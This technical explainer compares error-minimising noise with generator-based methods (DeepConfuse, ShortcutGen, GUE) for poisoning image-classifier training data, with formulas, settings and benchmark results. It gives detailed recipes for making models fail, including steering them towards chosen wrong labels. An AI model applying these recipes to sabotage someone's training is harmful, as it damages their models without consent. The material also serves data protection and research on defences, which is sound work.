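# Poisoning training data so that models fail: noise from a trained generator compared with iterative error-minimising noise

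## What availability poisoning is and how the two kinds of attack differ

Availability poisoning means changing training data so that a model trained on it performs badly on clean data in general. To poison an image classifier, an attacker adds faint noise to each training image. The images look the same to a person, but a network trained on them fails on ordinary ones. Data owners use the same technique to make the images they publish useless for training, and they call the altered images unlearnable examples. The noise can come from an optimisation that works on each image separately, or from a second network that takes an image and outputs its noise in one pass.

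### The poisoner, the trainer and the dataset

Researchers usually test these attacks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training images (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes, such as bird, ship and truck, and a separate test set. The poisoner gets the training images first and may shift each pixel value by at most 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-step scale of an ordinary image file. This limit is called the perturbation budget. The labels stay correct. The trainer then trains a new classifier, called the victim model, from scratch on the perturbed images. A stronger attack lowers the victim model's accuracy on unperturbed test images further, and random guessing would score 10%.

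Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, state that the poisoner does not know the victim model's architecture, random starting point or training routine. The poisoner therefore computes the noise on a stand-in, called the surrogate model, and hopes it will also work on the victim model. Almost every paper has its own name for the surrogate, such as "source model", "crafting model", "imaginary classifier" or "discriminator". Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, which introduced error-minimising noise, also assume that the poisoner gets only one attempt and cannot revise the images after release or interfere with training.

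At a budget of 8/255, the harm comes from the pattern of the noise and hardly at all from its strength. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Fowl and colleagues, a ResNet-18 (a standard 18-layer image classifier) reached 94.56% accuracy when trained on clean images and 90.52% when trained on images with random noise of that size. Their optimised noise, within the same budget, reduced accuracy to 6.25%.

### Neighbouring attacks

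A backdoor attack also alters training data, but it plants a trigger, a chosen pattern that makes the model give the output the attacker wants. The model behaves normally on inputs without the pattern. Huang and colleagues rule out backdoors as a way of protecting data because the trainer would still get a model that is accurate on clean data. Targeted poisoning is narrower still and is meant to cause errors on a few particular test samples, while availability poisoning is meant to cause errors on all of them.

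Older availability attacks had the same aim, but the attacker typically altered or injected only a small share of the training points, and the attacks worked best on simple models such as support vector machines. In *Learning to Confuse*, the paper behind the DeepConfuse method, Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019) instead let the poisoner change every image but limit the size of each change (0.032 on CIFAR-10, almost exactly 8/255). This level of control is realistic for anyone who releases their own dataset. Feng and colleagues give the example of an organisation that agrees to share internal data for peer assessment but does not want the recipient to build a good model from it.

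Adversarial examples are inputs perturbed at test time so that an already trained model misclassifies them. The mathematics overlaps heavily with that of availability poisoning, and one of the methods below consists of putting adversarial examples into the training set.

### Why the same noise counts as attack and as protection

The procedure is the same whoever runs it. Huang and colleagues have in mind a person who posts a selfie and does not want a face-recognition company to train on it. Fowl and colleagues have in mind social media companies, which could use it to protect their users' privacy and also to keep the competitive advantage that a large store of user data gives them. In *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) name anti-competitive use among the technique's ethical problems and concede that unlearnable data differs from availability poisoning mostly in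 intent.

Papers on this subject are easy to misread because what they call an "attack" or a "defense" depends on their point of view. Li and colleagues call the noise a "defense" and methods for recovering a usable model an "attack". Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, call the noise the attack. A survey by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, calls the owner the "protector" and whoever runs the unwanted pipeline the "adversary". "Poisoner" and "trainer" avoid the problem because they describe what each party does without implying who is in the right.

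Whether poisoning succeeds depends on its purpose. Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different proportions of the images perturbed. Clean test accuracy fell from 94.95% to 19.93% when every image was perturbed, but only to 86.85% when 80% were. An attacker who wanted to ruin the model would have failed in the 80% case. But a model trained on the clean 20% alone reached 84.30%, so the 40,000 perturbed images added only about two and a half points. An owner who wanted to make those images useless to the trainer would have largely succeeded. Huang and colleagues also perturbed only the bird class, and the resulting model could not recognise clean birds but did about as well as before on the other nine classes. A claim that a method "works" on partly poisoned data could therefore mean either that it ruins the model or that it withholds the data.

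### The objective, and why nobody solves it exactly

Write $x_i$ for a training image, $y_i$ for its label and $\delta_i$ for its perturbation. $F(x;\theta)$ is the victim model with parameters $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. Fowl and colleagues state the poisoner's problem as

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(x;\theta(\delta)),\,y)\big]$$

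$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i}\mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i),\qquad \|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of clean images and $\epsilon$ is the budget. In the constraint, the trainer picks the parameters that best fit the perturbed images. In the upper line, the poisoner picks perturbations to make those parameters do as badly as possible on clean images. The problem is bi-level, with one optimisation inside the other, because the poisoner cannot score a set of perturbations without knowing what model would result from training on them.

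Early attacks relied on the inner problem having an exact solution, which it has for a support vector machine but not for a deep network. To improve the noise by one gradient step, the poisoner has to know how each pixel of each training image affects the clean loss at the end of training, and that effect runs through every update the trainer makes. Fowl and colleagues describe the exact calculation for one step as unrolling the entire training procedure and backpropagating through it. Training for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 64 images takes about 78,000 updates, and the noise has about 154 million values to adjust. Liu, Wang and Gao (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator*, add that a direct solution requires Hessian matrices, the second derivatives of the loss, which is impractical with this many inputs and parameters.

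Liu and colleagues treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader (the poisoner) moves and a follower (the trainer) responds. They prove that an optimal strategy for the poisoner exists if the losses are continuous and the victim model's parameters lie in a closed and bounded set. They allow for imperfect training by letting the trainer end at any parameters whose training loss is within a margin $\eta$ of the minimum, and the poisoner has to plan for whichever of these does best on clean data. The proof does not show how to compute the strategy. Their method, GUE (Game Unlearnable Example), approximates it by simulating ten gradient steps of training at a time, and it measures the clean loss on the training images because the full distribution is unavailable. Every practical method either approximates the bi-level problem or replaces it with an easier one.

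### What the noise optimises

Comparing generator noise with error-minimising noise combines two questions: what quantity the noise optimises, and what produces the noise. Yu and colleagues sort availability attacks into three types by the quantity alone.

DeepConfuse and GUE keep the bi-level objective. Both optimise noise to raise the model's loss on clean data after training, but they approximate the inner training problem differently.

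Error-minimising noise drops that goal. Huang and colleagues solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(f'(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i),$$

where $f'$ is the surrogate model and $n$ the number of images. They too call this bi-level, but both levels push the same number down, and the loss on clean data appears nowhere in the formula. The reasoning is indirect. If the noise already brings an image's training loss close to zero, the model has no error left to correct and so learns little from the image itself. That clean accuracy then collapses is an experimental finding, which the objective does not guarantee.

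In targeted adversarial poisoning, the method of Fowl and colleagues, the poisoner trains a surrogate model on clean data, freezes it, and perturbs each training image until the frozen model classifies it as another class. A fixed permutation of the labels sets the target class (every bird is pushed towards "ship", say), and the dataset keeps the original labels. An untargeted version only raises the loss on the true label. The two are about equally strong on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the targeted version cut clean accuracy from 66.56% to 1.45%, while the untargeted version cut it only to 36.63%. Fowl and colleagues suspect that untargeted noise pushes most images towards a handful of classes, so it carries little information about the label and the victim model doesn't learn to use it. They also relabelled the perturbed images with the class the frozen model predicted,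 and models trained on the relabelled set did almost as well as models trained on clean images, because the noise adds real features of the wrong class.

This result contradicts an earlier one. Huang and colleagues had found that error-maximising noise, computed separately for each image, could not stop a network from learning, although error-minimising noise could. They took 20 optimisation steps per image, whereas Fowl and colleagues took 250 and also applied data augmentation while crafting the noise. These differences may explain much of the gap between the results.

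### What produces the noise

The attacks also differ in how they produce the noise. Error-minimising noise and targeted adversarial poisoning both use projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small gradient steps on a perturbation and clips it back into the budget after each one. This produces a stored perturbation, and a new image needs a new optimisation. DeepConfuse and GUE instead train a noise generator, a network $g$ that takes an image $x$ and outputs its perturbation $g(x)$. In the bi-level objective, $g(x_i)$ replaces $\delta_i$, and the poisoner searches over the weights of $g$ instead of over pixels. A final layer $\epsilon\cdot\tanh(\cdot)$ keeps the output within the budget. The overview table of Li and colleagues lists GUE as unbounded, which does not fit this design. Once the generator is trained, a new image needs only one forward pass, though the noise may not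 work on images unlike the training set.

Noise also differs in how many images share it. Sample-wise noise gives each image its own perturbation, $x_i+\delta_i$, which makes 50,000 perturbations for CIFAR-10. Class-wise noise adds the same perturbation to all images with the same label, $x_i+\delta_{y_i}$, which makes ten. Huang and colleagues produce error-minimising noise in both forms. On CIFAR-10, the class-wise form was slightly stronger, with a ResNet-18 reaching 16.42% clean accuracy against 19.93% for the sample-wise form. Class-wise noise also takes less computation to make, but it is easier to expose. Yu and colleagues point out that a trainer who obtains the clean version of a single image could recover the shared pattern and remove it from the rest of the class. The generators in DeepConfuse and GUE take only the image as input, so their noise is sample-wise.

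ShortcutGen shows that whether a method uses a generator is independent of which loss it uses. It trains a noise generator with an error-minimising loss, using an untrained network with random weights as the surrogate (van Vlijmen, Kolmus and colleagues, *Generative Poisoning Using Random Discriminators*, 2022).

| What the noise optimises | Image by image, with PGD | With a noise generator |
|---|---|---|
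| Lower training loss | Error-minimising noise | ShortcutGen |
| Higher loss on a fixed, clean-trained model | Targeted adversarial poisoning | none of the five |
| Higher loss on clean data after training | none of the five | DeepConfuse, GUE |

GUE and error-minimising noise differ in both their objective and how they produce the noise, so we can't tell from their scores alone which of the two causes a difference. Comparing ShortcutGen with error-minimising noise comes closer to isolating the effect of the generator, because both use the same loss. However, Huang and colleagues keep training their surrogate while they compute the noise, whereas van Vlijmen and colleagues leave theirs unchanged, so this could also affect the scores.

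### Two uses of the word "generator"

Some papers on error-minimising noise use "noise generator" to mean the surrogate model, which is a classifier and does not output noise. Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, extend the method of Huang and colleagues to withstand adversarial training, in which the trainer perturbs the inputs to make the model less sensitive to small changes. They describe training a "robust error-minimizing noise generator", and they use the same term for the original method. Their surrogate is a ResNet-18 that takes an image and returns class scores. The noise comes from a PGD search for the perturbation that minimises a loss computed with those scores. *Stable Unlearnable Example* (2023) repeats the wording when it describes their work.

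The method of Fu and colleagues is slower than DeepConfuse or GUE, though the term may suggest otherwise. Once training ends, GUE poisons a new image by passing it through the network once, without its label. With the method of Fu and colleagues, the poisoner needs the label and has to run the search again for each new image. Each step of that search averages over several random transformations of the image, and for each transformation the poisoner runs a further PGD search for the worst perturbation the trainer might add.

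## How error-minimising noise is made by iteration

To make error-minimising noise, the poisoner alternates between training a surrogate model and adjusting the noise. The surrogate starts out untrained and changes along with the noise. For sample-wise noise, Huang and colleagues repeat three steps:

1. Update the surrogate's weights on $M$ small batches of perturbed images, to lower its loss.
2. Hold the weights fixed and adjust the noise on every image with $T$ steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), again to lower the loss.
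3. Measure the share of perturbed images that the surrogate still misclassifies. If it is below a threshold $\lambda$, stop. Otherwise return to step 1 with the current weights and noise.

The poisoner then adds the finished noise to the images and has no further use for the surrogate.

### The update and its settings

Write $x'_t$ for the perturbed image after $t$ steps. Each PGD step computes

$$x'_{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(x'_t-\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(f'(x'_t),y)\big)\Big).$$

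The gradient $\nabla_x\mathcal{L}$ shows, for each pixel value, how the loss would change if that value rose slightly. The update uses only the sign of the gradient, so every value moves by the same amount $\alpha$, in whichever direction lowers the loss. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then clips any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original image. The usual attack on a trained classifier has a plus sign where this formula has a minus, so it raises the loss.

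On CIFAR-10, $M$ is 10. The commands that Huang and colleagues published with their code give the other settings, for a ResNet-18 surrogate and a budget of 8/255:

| Setting | Sample-wise noise | Class-wise noise |
|---|---|---|
| PGD steps per round ($T$) | 20 | 1 |
| Step size ($\alpha$) | 0.8/255 | 0.8/255 |
| Error rate at which the loop stops ($\lambda$) | 1% | 10% |
| Images used to make the noise | all 50,000 | a subset (20%) |

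The step size is a tenth of the budget, so twenty steps add up to 16/255, enough to move a pixel's noise from one end of its permitted range to the other in one round.

### One step by hand

A logistic classifier with two inputs is small enough to work through on paper. Take weights $w=(1,-2)$, an input $x=(0.2,\,0.3)$ with label 1, and a budget of 0.1. The classifier's score is

$$z=1\times0.2-2\times0.3=-0.4,$$

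which corresponds to a probability of $p=1/(1+e^{0.4})=0.401$ for the correct label and a loss of $-\ln p=0.913$.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is $(p-1)\,w=(-0.599,\;1.197)$, so raising the first coordinate would lower the loss and raising the second would increase it. One step of the full budget against the sign of the gradient adds the noise $(+0.1,\,-0.1)$ and moves the input to $(0.3,\,0.2)$, where the score rises to $-0.1$ and the loss falls to 0.744. Noise of the opposite sign moves the input to $(0.1,\,0.4)$, where the score drops to $-0.7$ and the loss rises to 1.103.

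No other noise within the budget would lower the loss further. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) shows that, in general, the best perturbation for this loss is $y\,\epsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}(w)$, with labels written as $-1$ and $+1$. A deep network has no such formula because its gradient changes as the image changes, so the poisoner takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

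The loss fell only a little in this example because the noise could adjust only two inputs. The noise shifts the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, which is $0.1\times3=0.3$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If a linear classifier's weights averaged 0.05 in absolute value, a budget of 8/255 would shift the score by about 4.8. Starting from the same score of $-0.4$, the loss would fall to about 0.012.

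A model learns little from such an image because the gradient that trains its weights, $(p-1)\,x'$, shrinks as $p$ approaches 1. The factor $1-p$ is 0.599 for the clean input, 0.525 after the two-input step, and about 0.012 in the 3,072-value case.

For a linear classifier, the best noise depends on the label and the weights but not on the image. Every image with label 1 would get the same perturbation, so sample-wise and class-wise noise would be identical. The two kinds differ in practice because a deep network responds differently to each image.

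### Why surrogate training has to stay short

In adversarial training, the noise raises the loss while the model lowers it, so the model has to keep learning. In the loop for error-minimising noise, changing the weights and changing the noise both reduce the loss, and either could do so alone. A surrogate trained for long enough on clean images would classify almost all of them correctly, so the error rate would fall below the threshold before the noise had contributed anything. The error rate measures only how well the surrogate fits the perturbed images, not whether a victim model trained on them will fail on clean ones.

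Huang and colleagues therefore limit the number of weight updates. With batches of 128 images, ten updates cover 1,280 images, or 2.6% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The noise step that follows adjusts all 50,000 images twenty times. Most of the reduction in loss must then come from the noise. Plausibly, the surrogate then learns whatever faint regularities the noise already contains, and the following PGD steps strengthen them because the surrogate now responds to them.

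*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) tests the opposite extreme, a surrogate classifier fully trained on the clean data and then frozen. Its "hypocritical" perturbations also lower the loss on the correct label. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained on these images still reached 61.35% clean test accuracy, against 19.93% for the sample-wise noise of Huang and colleagues. The 61.35% comes from a single run, and the PGD settings also differed, but the hypocritical noise was less effective despite using more and larger steps (100 steps, each a fifth of the budget).

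A simplified model in the same paper suggests why. Each example has a label of $-1$ or $+1$, one strong feature whose average equals the label, and $d$ weak features whose averages are only $\eta$ times the label. Every feature varies randomly with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best classifier weights each feature by its average. A poisoner who pushes the weak features towards the correct label by $2\eta$ triples their averages, so a classifier fitted to the perturbed data gives them three times their optimal weight. With $\sigma=1$, $\eta=0.01$ and 10,000 weak features, the paper's formulas give a clean accuracy of 92.1% for the classifier fitted to clean data and 89.7% for the one fitted to perturbed data. Pushing the weak features away from the correct label by the same amount reduces clean accuracy to 50%.

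Noise that exaggerates the real features of an image's correct class does little harm, because those features still predict the label on clean images. A surrogate that has already learned the real features tends to produce this kind of noise. To make the victim model fail, the noise has to add a pattern that clean images lack.

The noise in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* works well after anything from 10 to 80 epochs of surrogate training, but this does not contradict the point above because the noise has a different purpose. It is meant to make adversarially trained models easier to fool at test time, and the victim model's clean accuracy rose from 82.17% to 88.07%.

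### One pattern for a whole class

For class-wise noise, the poisoner keeps a single pattern $\delta_k$ for each class $k$ and updates it with one image after another. For a bird class, the poisoner adds the current pattern to a clean image of a bird, takes one gradient step, clips the updated pattern to the budget, and carries it over to the next bird. This continues through every round of the loop. Changes that lower the loss on one bird but raise it on the next tend to cancel out, while changes that lower it on most birds accumulate. A single pattern has to suit thousands of images, which may be why Huang and colleagues stop at an error rate of 10% instead of 1%.

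Huang and colleagues make class-wise patterns from 20% of the training images and then add them to all the images, including the 80% not used in the optimisation. This makes the class-wise form more practical for someone who keeps publishing new images. On their project page, they describe preparing a pattern for each category from a public dataset, so that a user only has to pick the category that matches the photo.

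Fowl and colleagues object that the iterative method needs the whole training set at once, whereas a social media company receives images day by day. The objection holds for sample-wise noise, because the loop uses every image. It is weaker for class-wise noise, because the company can add an existing pattern to a new image, though it would still need enough images of each class at the start.

Someone who wants to protect only their own photos has a single class of data, and a surrogate can't learn to tell classes apart from only one class. Huang and colleagues say that the noise should ideally come from a separate dataset, with a step that matches each class to be protected to the best-fitting class in that dataset. For simplicity, they define the algorithm on the data it protects instead.

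### Results with ResNet-18

Huang and colleagues perturbed every training image in four image datasets and trained new models on the perturbed images. SVHN contains photographs of house-number digits, CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and the ImageNet subset contains the first 100 ImageNet classes. The table compares the clean test accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on clean images with that of one trained on perturbed images.

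| Dataset | Random guessing | Sample-wise: clean, perturbed | Class-wise: clean, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 10% | 96.02%, 8.22% | 95.98%, 9.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 94.77%, 19.93% | 94.95%, 16.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 70.96%, 14.81% | 70.50%, 3.95% |
| ImageNet subset | 1% | 60.42%, 12.20% | 76.52%, 2.70% |

Fowl and colleagues list almost the same figure for this noise on CIFAR-10, 19.85%.

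The two ImageNet columns are not directly comparable. To save computation, Huang and colleagues trained on only 20% of the subset for sample-wise noise, which is why the clean model in that column is so much weaker.

Huang and colleagues aim to reduce the victim model's performance to that of random guessing. Sample-wise noise achieves this on SVHN, but on CIFAR-100 it leaves accuracy at almost fifteen times chance, so the model still learned something useful from the images. Class-wise noise comes much closer to chance on CIFAR-100, but its advantage over sample-wise noise is small on CIFAR-10 and absent on SVHN.

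### The face-recognition study

Huang and colleagues also tested the case that motivated their work, in which a few people protect their photos and everyone else's stay clean. They added error-minimising noise to the training photos of 50 people in WebFace, a large collection of labelled face photographs. The trained model identified clean photos of those 50 people with 16% accuracy, compared with 86% for the others.

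Face identification means assigning a photo to one of the people in the training set. Face verification means deciding whether two photos show the same person. The model could still verify faces when only the 50 people were protected, which is unsurprising because it had learned from the many clean identities how faces differ. This limits how much the noise can protect an individual, since a company that compares new photos with a clean one it already holds may not need to have trained on that person.

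Fowl and colleagues repeated the identification test with their class-targeted noise at a budget of 8/255 and reported 8% accuracy on the protected people, half the figure for error-minimising noise. They made the noise with a recognition model already trained on WebFace, so their result depends on having a capable model for the same kind of data. The iterative method instead trains its surrogate from scratch.

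### What the user has to choose

How much the surrogate is trained can matter more than how closely it resembles the victim model. The surrogate doesn't have to be a deep network. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) uses only linear classifiers, which *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for keeping data out of models, describes as a way to generate noise faster. Huang and colleagues used ResNet-18 throughout, and the noise also worked on other architectures, though less well on some.

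The loss that the surrogate minimises also matters. Ordinary error-minimising noise lowers the loss only at the perturbed image itself, so adversarial training can raise that loss again. Fu and colleagues therefore minimise the adversarial training loss instead.

If PGD takes too few steps, or steps that are too small, the noise stays well below the allowed limit. For example, five steps of 0.8/255 move a pixel by at most 4/255. This is somewhat less of a problem in the iterative loop, because each round starts from the previous round's noise and a pixel can keep moving. Methods with a frozen surrogate make the noise in a single search, which helps to explain why Fowl and colleagues needed 250 steps.

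If the number of weight updates $M$ is too high, the surrogate learns the real images and the loop can stop with weak noise. The stopping rule doesn't detect weak noise, so the poisoner has to train a fresh model on the perturbed images and measure its accuracy on clean images before releasing the perturbed ones.

Class-wise noise is easier to detect than sample-wise noise, but its effect depends much less on how the poisoner makes it. Class-wise noise in *Better Safe Than Sorry* reduced accuracy to 13.58%, using the same frozen, clean-trained surrogate whose sample-wise noise left accuracy at 61.35%. Even a random pattern for each class, with no optimisation, reduced it to 10.12%.

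A low final accuracy with class-wise noise is therefore weak evidence that the optimisation helped. The benefit of optimising shows up earlier in training. Huang and colleagues found that class-wise random noise takes full effect only after about 15 epochs, so a trainer who stops before then can still get a useful model. Accuracy peaked at about 50% with class-wise error-maximising noise, but stayed below 23% throughout training with error-minimising noise, whether sample-wise or class-wise.

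## How a network is trained to produce the noise

DeepConfuse, ShortcutGen and GUE train a generator to produce the noise instead of searching for it image by image. The three generators are similar, but their training differs, mainly in how each method treats the surrogate model. DeepConfuse trains hundreds of surrogates from scratch, ShortcutGen uses one that is never trained, and GUE trains one together with the generator.

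### The generator and its output layer

All three generators take an image and return an array of the same size. DeepConfuse and GUE use an encoder-decoder, in which the encoder condenses the image into a smaller set of features and the decoder expands these back to image size. For ImageNet and MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits), DeepConfuse uses four convolutional layers in the encoder and four in the decoder. For CIFAR-10 it uses a U-Net, a larger encoder-decoder with direct links between matching layers that carry fine detail from the encoder to the decoder. GUE also uses a U-Net, while ShortcutGen's generator follows the ResNet design.

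In DeepConfuse and GUE, the final layer computes $\epsilon\cdot\tanh(u)$ from the decoder's raw output $u$, which keeps the noise within the budget $\epsilon$. At a budget of 8/255, a raw output of 0.5 becomes noise of 3.7/255 and a raw output of 2 becomes 7.7/255.

With tanh, the gradient at a raw output of 2 is still about 7% of its value at zero. Clipping the raw output at the budget would limit the noise just as well, but the gradient would be zero at every pixel beyond the limit, so the generator could not learn from them. Van Vlijmen and colleagues use a soft limit similar to tanh in ShortcutGen, also to get more accurate gradients.

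To train the generator, the poisoner computes how the loss changes with each pixel, as in PGD, and then passes that gradient back through the generator to its weights. Unlike a PGD step, a change to the generator's weights alters the noise on every image, and similar images tend to get similar noise. The generator also has to produce the right pattern from the image alone, because it doesn't receive the label.

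### An early autoencoder for injected points

*Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2017) trained a network to make poisoned data before anyone used the term "unlearnable examples". The attacker knows the target network's exact weights and injects mislabelled points, one at a time, while the network keeps retraining. To improve a point, the attacker has to know how each of its pixel values affects the network's loss on normal data after the network has trained on that point, which requires a second derivative. The paper's baseline method estimates each effect by changing the value slightly and measuring the loss again, and it repeats this for all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

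The faster method uses an autoencoder to produce a new version of the poisoned point in each round. The target network trains on the point once, and the attacker measures the network's loss on a group of normal images. The attacker then updates the autoencoder using the gradient of that loss and a reward based on how much the loss has changed since the previous round.

With a group of 1,000 normal CIFAR-10 images, the autoencoder made one poisoned point in 14.4 seconds, 239 times faster than the other method, which took 3,448 seconds. Both methods reduced the target network's accuracy to about 21%. With a group of ten MNIST images, the autoencoder was only slightly faster (3.8 seconds against 4.2) and did less damage, reducing accuracy to 16.4% compared with 9.7% for the other method.

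Much of the 239-fold speedup is due to the slow baseline. DeepConfuse uses automatic differentiation, which can compute the effect of all the pixels together. The autoencoder also relies on a heuristic, since it receives the gradient with respect to the normal images, while the attacker wants the gradient with respect to the poisoned point.

Yang and colleagues also found that their injected points caused a much larger loss than normal data, so a trainer could detect them by monitoring the loss. That check would not expose error-minimising noise, which lowers the loss on correctly labelled images.

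### DeepConfuse: replaying a recorded training run

The generator has weights $\psi$ and the surrogate has weights $\theta$. The surrogate's average loss, measured against the correct labels, is $L_{\text{pert}}(\psi,\theta)$ on perturbed images and $L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)$ on clean ones. The poisoner wants $L_{\text{clean}}$ to be high after the trainer has made $L_{\text{pert}}$ low.

Feng and colleagues train the generator in 500 trials. Each trial has four steps:

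1. Give the surrogate new random weights.
2. Train the surrogate on perturbed images while the generator stays fixed. Before each update $i$, record the surrogate's current weights $\theta_i$ and the batch of images.
3. Return to the start of the recording. For each entry, load the weights and the batch, perturb the batch with the current generator, and take one practice step of training:
$$\theta'=\theta_i-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{pert}}(\psi,\theta_i).$$
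4. Measure the loss of $\theta'$ on clean images and change the generator to raise it, then go on to the next entry:
$$\psi\leftarrow\psi+\beta\,\nabla_\psi L_{\text{clean}}(\theta').$$

$\alpha$ is the surrogate's learning rate and $\beta$ is the generator's. Feng and colleagues call the practice step a pseudo-update because the poisoner discards $\theta'$ after using it once.

The clean loss contains no noise, so the generator can influence it only through the practice step. For a small step,

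$$L_{\text{clean}}(\theta')\approx L_{\text{clean}}(\theta_i)-\alpha\,\nabla L_{\text{clean}}(\theta_i)\cdot\nabla_\theta L_{\text{pert}}(\psi,\theta_i).$$

The dot product measures how far training on the perturbed images moves the weights in the direction that also helps on clean images. The generator learns to reduce this dot product. When it is zero, the practice step doesn't improve accuracy on clean images, and when it is negative, the step reduces that accuracy.

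A logistic classifier with two inputs is enough to show the effect. Its weights start at zero, the learning rate is 1, and the clean input is $(0.2,\,0.3)$ with label 1. The loss starts at 0.693. One training step on an input $x'$ changes the weights to $0.5x'$.

| Noise | Input used for training | Weights after the step | Loss on the clean input |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0.2, 0.3) | (0.10, 0.15) | 0.661 |
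| (−0.1, −0.1) | (0.1, 0.2) | (0.05, 0.10) | 0.673 |
| (−0.3, −0.3) | (−0.1, 0.0) | (−0.05, 0.00) | 0.698 |

Noise of 0.1 slows the classifier's learning. Noise of 0.3 leaves it slightly worse on the clean input than before it trained.

The practice step simulates only one update, although the objective concerns the model at the end of training. DeepConfuse partly compensates by repeating the step at every recorded stage of the surrogate's training, from random weights to the trained model. Starting each trial with new random weights also keeps the generator from relying on features specific to one surrogate.

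### Why plain alternation fails

Feng and colleagues report that neither network converged in practice under a simpler scheme, which alternated between updating the surrogate on one perturbed batch and updating the generator. They took their solution from Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that becomes more stable when the training targets come from a separate copy of the network that is updated less often.

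The paper does not analyse why plain alternation fails, but the objective suggests a cause. The objective measures how a classifier performs after training on the noise of one generator. Under plain alternation the generator changes after every batch, so the surrogate trains on noise from a long series of generators, and a pattern it learned early on may no longer be in the images. Keeping the generator fixed during step 2 ensures that the recorded run shows how the surrogate responds to a single generator. Alternation causes less trouble in the loop for error-minimising noise because both updates lower the same loss.

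### The memory-saving version

Recording a full training run takes a lot of memory because each recorded step includes a copy of all the surrogate's weights. The surrogate for CIFAR-10 is a small network with five convolutional layers and roughly 390,000 weights. At four bytes per weight, 1,000 recorded steps would need about 1.6 gigabytes. A ResNet-18, with about 11 million weights, would need about 45 gigabytes.

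To avoid this, Feng and colleagues copy the generator at the start of each trial. At every training step, the practice step and the generator update use the copy, while the surrogate's actual update uses noise from the original. At the end of the trial, the copy replaces the original. The surrogate therefore still trains against a fixed generator, but the poisoner can discard each set of surrogate weights immediately. Given the same batches in the same order, this method computes the same updates as the version that stores the weights, so discarding them does not reduce the quality of the noise.

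### Results on MNIST and two ImageNet classes

On MNIST, DeepConfuse reduced clean test accuracy from 99.32% to 0.25%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the model had learned to tell the digits apart but gave them the wrong labels. Raising the loss on clean data encourages this, because a confident mistake produces a higher loss than a guess.

The MNIST budget was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the usual 8/255. Feng and colleagues also tried smaller budgets, and accuracy dropped suddenly once the budget passed 0.15. The 0.25% figure is therefore a poor guide to how DeepConfuse performs on photographs at 8/255. Their CIFAR-10 models kept 28.77% accuracy at almost exactly that budget.

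The ImageNet experiment used only two classes, bulbuls (a family of songbirds) and jellyfish, with 2,600 training images and a budget of 0.1. Accuracy fell from 88.5% to 54.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 11 points over ten repetitions, and the test set had only 100 images. The experiment shows that the method can handle 224 by 224 pixel images, but it gives little evidence of how well the method would work with a thousand classes.

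### Choosing which mistakes the model makes

DeepConfuse can also steer the victim model towards particular errors. The poisoner picks a rule that assigns a wrong label to each class. In step 4, the poisoner lowers the loss of $\theta'$ on clean images with these wrong labels, instead of raising the loss with the correct ones. Nothing else changes, and the published training data still has its correct labels.

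Feng and colleagues tested a rule that shifts every MNIST label up by one, so that the model should read 1 as 2 and 9 as 0. The model gave 79.7% of the test digits the intended wrong label, and its accuracy was 1.48%. With the ordinary version of DeepConfuse, 0.00% of the labels matched the rule. An owner who only wants to make data useless gains little from this control, but an attacker could exploit predictable errors.

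### ShortcutGen: a surrogate that nobody trains

ShortcutGen avoids the inner training problem altogether. van Vlijmen and colleagues give the surrogate random weights $\theta_0$ and freeze it. For each batch, the generator outputs the noise, the poisoner adds it to the images, and the frozen surrogate classifies the result. The poisoner then updates the generator to lower the loss on the correct labels:

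$$\min_\psi\ L_{\text{pert}}(\psi,\theta_0).$$

This is ordinary network training with a single loss. It needs neither a recorded trajectory nor second derivatives.

The starting point was *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), which trains a generator to make test-time adversarial examples. The generator learns to fool a fixed, pretrained classifier, and its noise also fools classifiers trained on quite different kinds of images. When van Vlijmen and colleagues used this framework with a well-trained classifier, the victim model lost only 2% accuracy. They got strong noise only after switching to a classifier with random weights.

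### Why a trained surrogate might fail here

van Vlijmen and colleagues offer an explanation, which they call a conjecture. A well-trained classifier responds to features that really do predict the class, so the generator can lower the loss by strengthening those features. A model that learns them from the perturbed images will still do well on clean ones. A random classifier links images to labels arbitrarily, so the generator has to lower the loss with patterns that have nothing to do with the class. As support, they cite earlier work in which random networks could detect foreground objects but were poor at telling classes apart.

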